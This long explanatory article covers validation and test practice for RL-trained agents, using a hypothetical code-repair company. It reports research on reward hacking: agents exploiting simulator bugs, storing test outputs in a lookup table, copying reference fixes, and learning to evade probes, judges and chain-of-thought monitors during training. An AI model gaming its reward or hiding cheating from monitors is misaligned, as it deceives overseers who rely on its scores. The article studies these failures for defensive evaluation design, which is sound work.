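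A release test on new stretches of motorway would have approved this policy if the test had scored it by average speed. A test scored by reward would likewise have approved some of the Riverraid agents, which found a simulator bug that froze their plane at the start of the level, where it could collect a reward for surviving without shooting. Holdout tiers that run on the same simulator all share the bug.

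Pan and colleagues also found that reward hacking occurred even where the proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated across runs. The correlation was negative in only one of the environments they tested, the merging task with average speed as its proxy. A high correlation among the current agent's runs is therefore weak evidence that the scorer will remain reliable under further training.

One way to detect reward gaming without access to the true reward is to compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy and raise an alarm if they differ too much. None of the three detectors tested was reliable. On a measure where guessing gets 50%, each scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks. Detection is difficult partly because a better policy also behaves differently from the trusted one.

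The study used small networks in simulators and doesn't establish how often language-model agents change so suddenly. But it does give the repair company a reason to audit each model separately, since a larger model might copy reference solutions even if its smaller predecessor never did.

### A measurement with two sets of tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares two scorers for coding agents by subtracting the pass rate on hidden tests from the pass rate on visible ones. It has 30 programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. For each task, the agent receives a written specification and visible tests, which it can run as often as it likes. The visible tests check features one at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features, as real users would, without adding requirements beyond the specification.

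The agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests in almost every task, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points in tasks whose reference programs had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points in tasks whose reference programs had more than 25,000. However, program size explains only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a poor predictor for any single run.

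In the most striking case, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the candidate with the best visible score, which was the lookup table. A company that selects checkpoints by a flawed score can make the same mistake.

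Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap between visible and hidden test pass rates as reward hacking, which is too broad. They classified few cases as deliberate exploits. More often, the agent had written each feature separately and the features didn't work together. For this reason, one database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. That is a serious defect, but an honest programmer could have produced it if the task was too hard for them.

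Exploiting the flaw in the traffic task took skill, while much of the gap in SpecBench reflects a lack of skill at the difficult part of the job. This may explain why the gaps in SpecBench were smaller for stronger models, even though Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents did worse on the true reward. A gap between two scorers shows that the first can't be trusted as a measure of quality, but finding out why requires looking at the failures.

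Making the visible tests more like the hidden ones, by having them combine features, shrank the gap in the database task from 35 points to 9 but widened the gap in the compiler task by 25 points. The repair company may therefore still need a second scorer even if it improves its training tests.

### Choosing an independent scorer

An independent scorer judges, without relying on the training reward, whether the agent did the intended task. It doesn't have to be perfect, but its mistakes should differ from those of the training reward.

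| Scorer | What it examines | How it can share the training reward's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | The repaired program's behaviour on new inputs | The same people may have written both sets of tests, with the same misunderstanding |
| Human review | The code change and the record of how the agent made it | Reviewers may trust a change because its tests pass |
| Outcome checks | What happens after the repair, such as whether the customer reports the bug again | The customer may not notice a fault that the tests also miss |
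| Separate specification | Requirements that another team wrote without seeing the tests | Both teams may have worked from the same incomplete bug report |

Hidden tests take few resources to run and would have caught the lookup-table compiler. They would not catch the repair agent's copying, because the copied code works, so the company also has to examine how the agent produced its fix. Zhao and colleagues report that on an earlier benchmark, EvilGenie, language models acting as judges detected reward hacking better than held-out tests did. Such judges also make mistakes. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, panels of them agreed with people 87.8% of the time.

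Human review can greatly change a measured success rate. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) cites an audit of fixes by GPT-4, now an old model, in which the apparent success rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97% after people checked the fixes by hand. But reviewers can be fooled. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand trained on human judgements of whether it had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. More reviewers looking through the same camera would have made the same mistake.

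Review is also expensive, so the company may want to check only a sample. If reviewers examine 50 passing runs chosen at random for hacking and find none, the company can be 95% confident that hacking affects fewer than about 6% of passes. This assumes that the runs are independent and that the reviewers miss nothing. Runs from a few repositories are not independent, so the real limit is higher.

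Outcome checks come closest to measuring what the company wants, but they are slow, and most can be run only once the agent is live. They can also become proxies themselves. If the company starts rewarding the agent for tickets that customers don't reopen, the agent may learn to write reassuring messages.

Shared errors are more dangerous than a scorer's average accuracy suggests. Training pushes the agent towards the cases the first scorer gets wrong, so the second scorer has to get those cases right. A scorer that misses one in ten of the 24 copied fixes in the validation tier would let two or three through. One that misses nearly the same cases as the tests, and so fails to catch four in five of the copied fixes, would let about 19 through, even if it is excellent on ordinary code.

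A detector built from the reward itself is especially vulnerable to this problem. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied language models trained with a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. They found that answers that gamed the reward, which they identified with GPT-4, tended to lie far from the language model's earlier answers in the reward model's internal representation. Their detector flags these outliers, and developers can stop training when the share of flagged answers rises.

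This alarm is useful and takes little compute. But because the reward and the alarm come from the same network, a hack that the network represents as an ordinary answer could earn a high reward without setting off the alarm. Miao and colleagues also penalize distance in this representation during training, which raises the separate problem of training against a detector, covered in the next section.

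The independent scorer should also stay out of the training reward. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a design that the repair company could copy. It trains language models on programming problems with an evaluator that has a known weakness, and uses a stricter evaluator only for auditing. Comparing the two pass rates shows whether an improvement is real. If the company added its strict scorer to the reward, it would need another scorer to find out how the agent had adapted.

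### Holding back part of the goal

A more speculative proposal applies the training and validation split to the goal itself. In this proposal, a plan that exploits a loophole in a goal is like a model that overfits its data. Developers in supervised learning can hold some data back because they have more than they need to identify a good model. A goal is usually a single short statement with no part that can be held back, so the designers first have to describe what they want in several overlapping ways. These can include descriptions of the outcome, the kind of plan that should lead to it, and its later effects.

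The designers then divide these descriptions into a target goal and a validation goal. The AI system plans to achieve only the target goal, and the designers check whether the plan also satisfies the validation goal. For the repair agent, the target goal might be that the tests pass and the reported error disappears. The validation goal might be that the program also handles similar inputs correctly, and that the agent worked out the fix from the code it was given. If a plan satisfies the validation goal without having been optimised for it, that is good evidence that the plan does what the designers intended. If it fails, they should stop and rework the goal. But if they keep reworking it until a plan passes, they are in effect training on the validation goal.

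A system that knows about the check may plan around it. The proposal therefore builds the check into the system's goal, which is to pursue the target goal if it is correctly specified and to shut down otherwise. To find out which applies, the system works out what plan it would make if the target goal were its only goal, then tests this plan against the validation goal. It should treat the answer as a fact to discover, like a past event, and not as something to influence. As a precaution, the designers can make the system prefer shutting down, so that if it rigs the test, it will rig it in favour of shutting down.

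The scheme relies on the imagined planner not knowing about the check. It also requires, as the author accepts, that designers understand the system's model of the world and its goals well enough to edit them, which nobody can yet do with a large language model.

One critic objected that people want AI systems to find clever, unexpected solutions, and that there is no principled difference between these and exploited loopholes, because people choose the label based on whether they like the result. On this view, a mechanism that blocks loopholes would also block clever solutions. Krakovna and colleagues similarly place clever solutions and loopholes on a spectrum and see no objective way to tell them apart.

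The author replied that the principled difference is whether a plan exploits a gap between the stated goal and the real one. Information about the real goal can reveal this, and the validation goal provides such information as long as it contains only things people actually want. The critic answered that holding back requirements that seem redundant is good conservative design, particularly if a shutdown leads the organisation to investigate, but that holding back mere expectations about what a solution will look like rules out surprising solutions. The author agreed and conceded that the proposal may have included too many expectations.

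This answers much of the objection, but the choice of held-back conditions becomes crucial. The repair company has a real requirement that the agent not copy the reference solution, because copying won't work on customers' tickets. A rule that the fix should change no more than two files is only an expectation, and it could halt an agent that had found a better repair.

Another commenter doubted that the system would leave the test alone, because a system that prefers some plans to others may also prefer some test results and try to bring them about. The author compared the system to a patient who doesn't tamper with a medical test because he needs the true result to decide what to do. The commenter replied that a true result is useful in this way only to a system that already wants what people really want, which nobody can assume. The author maintained that the conditional goal makes the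 information valuable even when the target goal is flawed. They did not settle the matter.

The repair company can rely less on the agent's motives by running the held-back checks itself. It should keep them on machines the agent can't reach and apply them to a policy with frozen weights.

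## Tuning and selection on validation environments

Once the repair company has a scorer it can trust, it uses the 150 validation tasks to choose the training settings and then the one policy it will put forward for release. The more options it compares on these tasks, the more the winner's score overstates how well it would perform on new tasks.

### The tuning loop

A *configuration* is one combination of hyperparameters. Suppose the company starts with eight of them.

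1. It trains each configuration on the 700 training tasks three times, with a different training seed each time. This produces 24 policies.
2. It freezes the policies and runs each one on the 150 validation tasks.
3. It averages the three scores for each configuration and compares the averages.
4. It uses the comparison to choose new configurations, and repeats the steps until its budget runs out.
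5. It picks the best policy as its candidate.

The company needs several seeds because a single good run may be luck. Eimer and colleagues found that in most cases the results of neighbouring hyperparameter values overlapped. Some of the best single runs came from unstable configurations whose typical run was poor.

In one tuning recipe, developers choose the range of each hyperparameter, the tuning method, the budget and the score before they start tuning. Developers who leave the budget open can keep tuning until they get a result they like. The recipe also uses different seeds and environment variations for tuning and testing, including the seeds for the environment, the starting states, the agent and the tuning tool.

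There are many ways to carry out step 4. A *grid search* tries every combination, so the compute it needs grows quickly with the number of hyperparameters. Seven hyperparameters with three values each make 2,187 combinations. *Random search* draws combinations at random. Other methods use earlier scores to guide the search. DEHB gives many configurations a short training run and continues only the promising ones. PB2 trains a population of agents in parallel and adjusts their hyperparameters as they learn.

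Whichever tuning tool the company uses is also a learner, as in the scheme Patterson and colleagues sketched for choosing hyperparameters across several environments. Two tuners may select different hyperparameters using the same environments, and one set may generalise better. A tuner can have its own hyperparameters, such as the number of runs per configuration.

The validation environments are the tuner's training data, even though no policy trains in them. The winning configuration's validation score is therefore a kind of training score, and about as trustworthy. A tuner can overfit by finding a configuration that happens to work with the training seeds it tried, or one that happens to suit the validation tasks.

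### Overfitting to the tuning seeds

In 2023, Eimer and colleagues measured the effect of seeds on tuning. They tuned PPO, a common training algorithm, on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm. They also tuned SAC, another algorithm, on Pendulum, a similar task with a single pole. Each tuning method had a budget of ten full training runs and scored configurations by their average result on 1, 3, 5 or 10 seeds. The researchers then tested the winning configuration on seeds that had not been used for tuning.

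Each cell below gives the average cost on the tuning seeds, then on the unseen seeds. Cost is the reward with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Task and number of tuning seeds | DEHB | PB2 | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, 1 | 70.6 / 341.3 | 305.3 / 353.7 | 77.8 / 136.8 |
| Acrobot, 3 | 76.2 / 381.1 | 301.2 / 411.3 | 88.2 / 98.8 |
| Acrobot, 5 | 79.3 / 465.1 | 228.5 / 471.8 | 89.2 / 116.8 |
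| Acrobot, 10 | 156.0 / 464.8 | 404.9 / 474.4 | 108.3 / 100.1 |
| Pendulum, 1 | 111.5 / 150.5 | 77.8 / 840.7 | 88.6 / 168.3 |
| Pendulum, 3 | 125.0 / 144.8 | 133.3 / 171.0 | 150.7 / 159.0 |
| Pendulum, 5 | 127.3 / 350.2 | 134.0 / 661.3 | 134.8 / 397.8 |
| Pendulum, 10 | 742.4 / 318.6 | 282.0 / 468.6 | 144.5 / 150.2 |

With one tuning seed on Acrobot, DEHB found a configuration with a cost of 70.6, the best in the table, but its cost on unseen seeds was 341.3, almost five times as high. Random search did slightly worse on the tuning seed but far better on the unseen ones. PB2 did badly on both, so its main problem on Acrobot was failing to find a good configuration. On Pendulum, PB2 had the lowest tuning cost of the three methods, but its test cost was more than ten times as high.

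Using more tuning seeds did not reliably improve test results. On Pendulum, all three methods had better test results with three tuning seeds than with one, but much worse results with five. On Acrobot, DEHB and PB2 got worse with more seeds, while random search improved. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over many seeds makes tuning harder, even though it can reduce overfitting.

The table is better evidence that the gap exists than for any particular number of seeds. The spreads are very large. For example, DEHB's cost of 350.2 on Pendulum has a standard deviation of 418.2. The paper also reports the number of test seeds inconsistently, as 5 in the text and 10 in the table's caption.

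Larger experiments on simulated robots and video games, which tuned on 5 seeds and tested on 10, also showed overfitting to the tuning seeds. In the game Bigfish, PB2's configuration did about five times worse on the test seeds than on the tuning seeds. Random search overfitted on the robot tasks when it had a larger budget. Automatic tuning was still worthwhile, because DEHB ranked ahead of the published settings on both sets of tasks with at most 64 training runs. The published settings for the video games had taken 810 runs to find.

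These results concern configurations, but the repair company deploys a policy. If it freezes and deploys the weights from a lucky run, it keeps whatever that run learned. But if it retrains the winning configuration, perhaps to add new tasks, it uses a new seed and may get a much worse policy. The same can happen to a team that refits the winner on the training and validation tasks together, as is done in supervised learning. In both cases, the old policy's score is little evidence of how good the new policy is.

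### What later work confirms and qualifies

The choice of environments matters as well as the choice of seeds, so the problem is in one respect worse than Eimer and colleagues' results suggest. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments in which a researcher tunes on two of six environments, then evaluates the chosen settings on all six with 250 seeds. The conclusions varied a great deal between experiments even with 100 tuning seeds, and more with only three. Tuning on four environments needed so many seeds that it saved no computation over tuning on all six. The repair company's validation tasks come from only six repositories, so it should expect some of its choices to be specific to those six.

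*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports how much extra seeds narrow the confidence interval. Averaged over its tasks, the interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. Beyond five, each new seed usually helped little for the compute it required. But with ten seeds, the interval was about 5% on the easiest tasks and still about 30% on the hardest, so a team would have to measure the spread on its own task before choosing the number of seeds.

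Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, studied policies trained on fixed datasets rather than by interacting with an environment. They confirm that tuning can change which method looks best. Across 49 datasets, the algorithm IQL overtook another, BCQ, once they had tuned both. But they also derived default configurations that transferred well between datasets, whereas Eimer and colleagues had warned that published settings typically transfer badly. If good defaults exist for a company's kind of task, it can try fewer configurations, which saves money and reduces the risk of overfitting. Omi and colleagues' evidence comes from robot control, navigation and Atari games, so it doesn't establish that such defaults exist for software repair.

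Some researchers now routinely use separate seeds for tuning and evaluation. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran 200 trials per tuning run and started the tuning seeds at an offset of 100,000 to keep them separate from the evaluation seeds. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) tuned with 4 seeds and reported results from 10 new ones, but on one of its benchmarks it tuned on tasks 2 and 4 of each group of five and then reported results on all five. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms that were all tuned on the same tasks, but it would overestimate their performance on unfamiliar ones.

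### When more tuning makes the choice worse

An inflated validation score does no harm if the tuner still picks the right configuration. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) defines *meta-overfitting* as the gap between the selected configuration's validation result and its true performance. It defines *overtuning* as the true performance lost by moving on to a worse configuration, measured against the best of all configurations that had the top validation score at some point during tuning.

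For example, suppose the company tries three configurations in turn and each takes the lead:

| Configuration | Validation score | True solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 57% |
| B | 62% | 61% |
| C | 66% | 59% |

The company ends up with C, whose validation score is 7 points higher than its true solve rate. This gap is meta-overfitting. The overtuning is only 2 points, because the company could have stopped at B, which has a true solve rate of 61%. Schneider and colleagues also express overtuning as a share of the available improvement. Tuning could have raised the true solve rate by 4 points, from A to B, and the company lost half of that gain. A share above 1 means the tuner has chosen something worse than its starting point.

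In a reanalysis of tuning records from seven collections of supervised learning experiments, about 60% of the tuning runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the available improvement. In about 10%, the tuner's final configuration was worse than the first one it tried. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved the test result. Overtuning varied greatly between collections. One had almost none, while in two others it occurred in more than half the runs.

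These percentages are not a reliable guide to reinforcement learning, where results vary more between seeds, but the distinction still applies. The company therefore has two separate reasons for caution, because its winning policy is probably not as good as it looks and may not be the best one it has already trained.

### How much the best score overstates the winner

*Selection inflation* is the amount by which the best of several noisy scores overstates the winner's true quality. Patterson and colleagues call its cause maximization bias. If a developer compares many equally good configurations, some will score too high by luck, and the developer will pick one of those. The reported result is higher with 1,000 such configurations than with 100, even though the algorithm is the same.

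The company can work out the size of the effect. Suppose all 24 of its policies truly solve 60% of tasks, and treat the 150 validation tasks as independent for now. The standard error of each score is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 150) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

If a single score has a probability p of staying below some mark, then 24 independent scores all stay below it with probability p²⁴. For this to be one half, p must be about 0.972, and a normally distributed score has that chance of staying below 1.9 standard errors above its mean. So half the time, the best score is above 67.6%. Its expected value is slightly higher, at 1.95 standard errors:

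expected best score = 60 + 1.95 × 4 ≈ 68%

The inflation is therefore about 8 points. It grows with the number of policies, though ever more slowly.

| Policies compared | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 8 | 66% |
| 24 | 68% |
| 100 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 73% |

This could easily lead to a bad release. If all 24 policies were exactly as good as the incumbent, which solves 55% of tasks, the highest score among them would still average about 63%. That 8-point improvement would look like a clear success but would be due entirely to chance.

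Two of the assumptions need correcting. The 24 scores are not independent, because every policy attempts the same tasks. If the validation set happens to be easy, all the scores rise together, and this shared luck doesn't help any one policy to win. Let r be the correlation between the scores of any two policies. Only the remaining part of the variance, 1 − r, separates them, so the inflation becomes:

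inflation = 1.95 × standard error × √(1 − r)

At a correlation of 0.5, the expected best score falls from 68% to 65.5%, and at 0.9 it falls to 62.5%. The shared luck still makes every score uncertain, but the error can go in either direction.

The tasks are not independent either, because they come from six repositories. With the design effect of 3.4 from the earlier example, the standard error rises from 4 points to about 7.4, which inflates the best score more. If the correlation between the policies' scores is about 0.7, the two corrections cancel and the expected best score is 68% again. The company can roughly estimate the design effect and the correlation by comparing the 24 policies' results on each task and each repository.

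Real policies also differ in quality, so selection brings a real gain as well as inflation. Suppose the true solve rates have a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 4 points, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of 24 scores will then be about 71% on average. Half of the variance in the scores comes from true differences between policies, so half of the winner's 11-point lead over the mean is real, and its true solve rate is about 65.5% on average. The company was right to choose this policy, but announcing 71% would overstate its solve rate by about 5.5 points on average.

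The usual remedy is to evaluate the chosen configuration again on new data. Patterson and colleagues describe a two-stage version, in which researchers choose a configuration using a few seeds and then evaluate it on many fresh ones. They object that this discards the data from the first stage and can give a precise estimate for a configuration that isn't the best one, so it tends to underestimate what the algorithm could achieve. To fix this, they propose resampling the original runs many times and repeating the choice each time, which shows how much the result depends on luck.

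Those reservations matter to a researcher who wants to know an algorithm's best possible performance. The repair company instead wants to know how good one particular policy is, and a fresh evaluation is the right way to measure that. The release test is such an evaluation, because it uses environments the company has not used for any choice.

### Choosing by a detector or training on it

A company can also select on measures other than solve rates. For example, the repair company could use its detector for copied fixes to reject any policy that copies too often, or it could subtract points from the reward whenever the detector flags a fix during training. Both approaches optimize against the detector, but they don't necessarily make it less reliable in the same way.

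A widely discussed argument from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, holds that they don't. Suppose developers have a list of training ideas, and a model trained with a randomly chosen idea has a 10% chance of being aligned. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Models | Pass the test |
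|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 100 | 90 |
| Misaligned | 900 | 90 |

The developers train a model, test it, and discard it if it fails. They then try another idea from the list, and repeat this until a model passes. Half of the models that pass are aligned, so testing raises the chance that the developers end up with an aligned model from 10% to 50%. Since 18% of models pass, they should expect to train about 5.6 models to get one that does.

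Now suppose the developers instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. The example assumes that a small change to the weights would let any misaligned model that fails the test pass it without becoming aligned. Training will probably make that change. The developers then have a model that passes, but the chance that it is aligned is still 10%.

The difference is that selection chooses among existing models, whereas training changes them. The 50% figure is calculated from the assumptions. The 10% figure is, as the argument's author acknowledges, a judgement about what training would do.

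Real validation is somewhere between the two. Developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next rather than drawing ideas at random, and they usually want the highest score, not just a pass. Both habits make selection more like training. The selection inflation described in the previous section also applies to detectors. The policy with the cleanest record out of 24 looks clean partly because the detector happened to miss its copying.

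The result also depends heavily on the starting numbers. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, selection raises the chance that the chosen model is aligned to only about 2%. A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. In the original example, requiring a model to pass two such tests instead of one would raise the chance from 50% to 90%, and would take about 11 trainings instead of 5.6. However, two tests designed by the same people are unlikely to have independent errors.

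### Objections to the argument

One objection is that training ideas don't succeed or fail independently. They come from the same research community and face the same difficulty, so perhaps most of them work or almost none do.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Developers who keep training models until one passes will eventually get a pass, since even misaligned models pass 10% of the time. Their chance of having an aligned model is then 10%, the same as without the test. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is 50%. If two models fail and the third passes, the chance is only about 1%, because the failures are strong evidence that no idea works.

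The author accepted that the method matters only when some ideas work and others don't, but doubted that every idea would work even if alignment turned out to be easy, so testing would still help. That seems right, but the objection means a company should count its failures and be suspicious of a pass that follows many of them. It should also use the failures to identify and drop bad training ideas, as another critic recommended, instead of picking from the list again at random.

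The other critic mainly objected that every training objective already includes some measure of good behaviour. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on whether to train on such measures, describes how much current practice depends on them. Developers of language models already have people or other models judge whether an answer looks good, and train on the judgements. Since developers can't keep every such measure out of training, they have to decide which ones to train on and which to hold back.

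Training on a measure can also raise the share of good models enough to make up for spoiling the measure. The calculation is short:

odds of aligned after selection = odds before × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

In the original example, the odds that a model is aligned are 10 to 90 and the pass rates are 90% for aligned models and 10% for misaligned ones, which gives even odds after selection. Suppose that training on the test raises the share of aligned models to 40%, but also teaches misaligned ones to pass 60% of the time. The odds before selection are now 40 to 60, and the test multiplies them by only 1.5. The result is even odds again, but the developers expect to train 1.4 models before one passes instead of 5.6. Training on the test would be the better policy if it raised the share of aligned models slightly more than this, and the worse one if it raised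 the share slightly less.

The essay tentatively favours training on some measures and keeping others for evaluation, but warns that the failures that survive training are the ones the training measure cannot detect. It cites an OpenAI experiment in which researchers penalised a coding model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in that reasoning.

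A company needs experiments, not just arithmetic, to determine which of these cases it is in, because the answer depends on how easily a model learns to evade a given detector.

### What happens when monitors become part of training

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports the most relevant experiments, which trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, in three environments, each with a known loophole. In a coding environment, the model could replace the function that ran the tests. In a medical chat environment, it earned part of the reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the third, it wrote short biographies and could score higher by inventing facts.

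The researchers used two kinds of monitor. A *probe* is a small classifier that classifies the model's internal activity, and a *judge* is a larger language model that evaluates its answers. When a monitor flagged an answer, the researchers either subtracted a penalty or dropped the answer from training (*screening*). They ran every experiment with ten seeds.

In the coding environment, most runs with simple penalties still ended in reward hacking, and the models solved fewer problems than models trained without the loophole. The models first exploited mistakes the probe already made. Later, their internal activity shifted in ways that lowered the probe's score. They learned this from the penalty alone, without direct information about how the probe worked.

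A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its usefulness. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors that had the right answer but randomly gave the wrong one some of the time. Those with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. With an artificial monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating earned an expected reward of 0.8, against about 1.25 for an honest attempt, and the model could not improve those odds because the mistakes were random. A real monitor makes the same mistakes repeatedly, so the model learns to exploit them during training.

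One result resembles the overfitting to tuning seeds. The researchers built a better probe from the cheating in three unmonitored training runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, the model neither cheated nor shifted its internal activity. With seven new seeds, the probe still prevented cheating, but the internal activity shifted about as much as it had with the ordinary probe. A company that tested its monitor only on the seeds used to build it would have missed this shift.

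Weak or infrequent penalties didn't stop the cheating, while strong ones mainly taught the model to evade the monitor. In the most aggressive setting, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only incorrect answers. Screening put less pressure on the model than penalties did, and when done with probes it entirely prevented the shift in internal activity. However, the model could still cheat in ways the probe had never detected. Screening with judges brought no benefit.

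More capable judges were no more accurate before training but were more robust during it. With the best of them, the model finished at 19.4% on honest coding performance, compared with 12.7% with the standard judge. Easier problems also helped, apparently because a model that can earn its reward honestly has less to gain from cheating. Without a monitor, all runs on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easy ones.

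Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to the other two environments, with good but uneven results. In the medical chats, both monitors reduced the rate of cheating to that of models trained without the loophole. In the biographies, an improved judge reduced the rate of cheating by 86 percentage points, and an improved probe reduced it by only 9. That probe had detected 68% of the cheating in the data it was built from, but only about 30% of the kind that emerged in training.

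An earlier paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, was more optimistic, reporting that its best methods matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in cheating. Early experiments in the coding environment used three seeds and half as many training steps, and a probe penalty prevented cheating in all of them. The later study differs in other ways too, but the contrast illustrates why three successful runs are weak evidence for a safety method.

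These results all come from one small model and from loopholes the researchers knew about. Larger models may be better at evasion, and real loopholes are harder to label. Wong and colleagues stress that no method removed the cheating completely without reducing performance, and that monitoring can't replace careful design of the environment. The repair company would therefore block access to reference solutions before considering whether to penalise their use.

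If copying persists, the company can screen flagged runs out of training with one detector and choose between policies with another. The second detector needs to be independent of the first, because in the coding experiments, evasion learned against one judge carried over to judges the model had never trained against. The training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%. A different language model with the same instructions is therefore not independent enough, and human review of a sample of runs would be a safer second check.

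## Why the test environments are used only once

The repair company consults its 150 validation tasks so often while choosing a candidate policy that a good score on them proves little. It may then run the candidate once on the 150 test tasks, which it has not used before, and must find new tasks before testing another candidate. This rule is expensive to follow, and a team whose candidate has narrowly failed will be tempted to break it.

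### The argument, step by step

1. A test score reflects both the candidate's quality and the luck of which tasks ended up in the test set.
2. A confidence bound allows for this luck. A 95% lower bound is too high for only 5% of the test sets the company might have drawn, as long as the company chose the candidate without knowing anything about the set it did draw.
3. A test score tells the developers something about that particular set, including the direction of its luck.
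4. If they use the score to decide what to build or test next, the next candidate depends partly on that luck.
5. The condition in step 2 therefore fails for the next candidate, and nobody knows the error rate of a second bound computed on the same tasks.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is disputed because the argument doesn't establish how much luck passes into the next candidate, which could be a lot or almost none.

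The argument also allows some second evaluations. If the company freezes two candidates before it sees any results, it can test both on the same tasks and correct for having tested two. Reuse becomes a problem when people act on a score. Even small decisions, such as dropping a feature, training for another week or giving the project another try, can carry information from the test set into the next candidate.

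### The price of testing several fixed candidates

For candidates chosen in advance, the correction is simple. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often an average of n independent results, each between 0 and 1, falls far from its true value. The union bound adds up the risks for k candidates. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on scoring machine learning competitions, combine the two:

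P(at least one of k scores is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n)

The release test is concerned only with scores that are too high, so the factor of 2 drops out. To keep the total risk at 5%, the company has to subtract this margin from every score:

ε = √[ln(k / 0.05) / (2n)]

The table gives the margin for 150 independent tasks. It also shows what happens if the company makes no correction and gives each candidate its own 5% risk of a false pass.

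| Candidates tested | Chance of at least one false pass, if the tests are independent | Upper limit from the union bound | Margin that keeps the total risk at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 10.0 points |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 11.1 points |
| 5 | 23% | 25% | 12.4 points |
| 10 | 40% | 50% | 13.3 points |
| 20 | 64% | 100% | 14.1 points |

The 40% is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, which assumes ten candidates that are all just below the standard, each tested on its own fresh set of tasks. When candidates are tested on the same tasks, their results are correlated, so the true figure may be different, but it cannot exceed 50%.

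"High Confidence Policy Improvement" (ICML 2015) gave the risk over k tests as at most 2δ, where δ is the risk in one test. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in the paper's errata. He added that nobody had yet shown whether the smaller bound, 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, holds for the paper's algorithm, because its tests share training data and so aren't independent.

The margin grows slowly. Testing ten fixed candidates instead of one takes only 3.3 more points, which a company might gladly pay.

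### How adaptive reuse defeats the correction

When test environments are reused adaptively, each new candidate depends on earlier scores, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to its score. Blum and Hardt show how misleading the scores can become, using an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject.

Suppose a contest has 4,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. A contestant submits 1,000 lists of random answers and sees the score of each. About half of the lists score 50% or better by luck. She keeps those and builds a final list by giving each question the answer that most of them gave.

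A kept list is right on about 50.6% of the questions on average. The majority vote accumulates this small edge over some 500 lists, so the final list should score about 61%. On new questions it would score 50%, because the contestant still knows nothing. If she had instead submitted the best of her 1,000 random lists, it would have scored about 52.6%. Those 2.6 points come from the selection inflation described in the previous section, and combining the lists adds more than 8 points.

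Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The attacker didn't need to know which 4,000. With a copy of Kaggle's scoring method, the public score became strongly biased as submissions accumulated, while the score on the other 8,000 labels stayed near chance.

They also prove that, with a probability of two in three, the attack's inflation grows at least in proportion to √(k/n). For fixed candidates, the error grows with √(log k / n). Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies √(k/n) by 10 but √(log k / n) by only 1.7. They cite results showing that, under a standard assumption about hard computations, no efficient method can keep giving accurate scores for many more than n² adaptively chosen classifiers.

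An honest team at the repair company can accidentally do something similar to submitting random answers. Suppose it tries 20 changes to the agent's instructions on the test tasks. Each change helps with some tasks and hurts with others, and none makes any difference on average across all software. On these 150 tasks, though, each moves the score up or down by about 2 points. The team merges the ten or so that raised it, by 1.6 points on average. If the effects add up, the score rises by 16 points even though the agent is no better. The rise would probably be smaller because real changes interfere with one another, but every step looks like ordinary engineering.

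### Search, test once, then deploy or keep the old policy

Research on safe policy improvement turns the rule into an algorithm. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, let the user choose a minimum performance and an error rate δ. The probability that the algorithm returns a policy below the minimum must be no more than δ. It works in four steps:

1. Put one fifth of the recorded episodes in a search set and reserve the other four fifths.
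2. Use the search set to find a single candidate policy.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected return from the reserved episodes.
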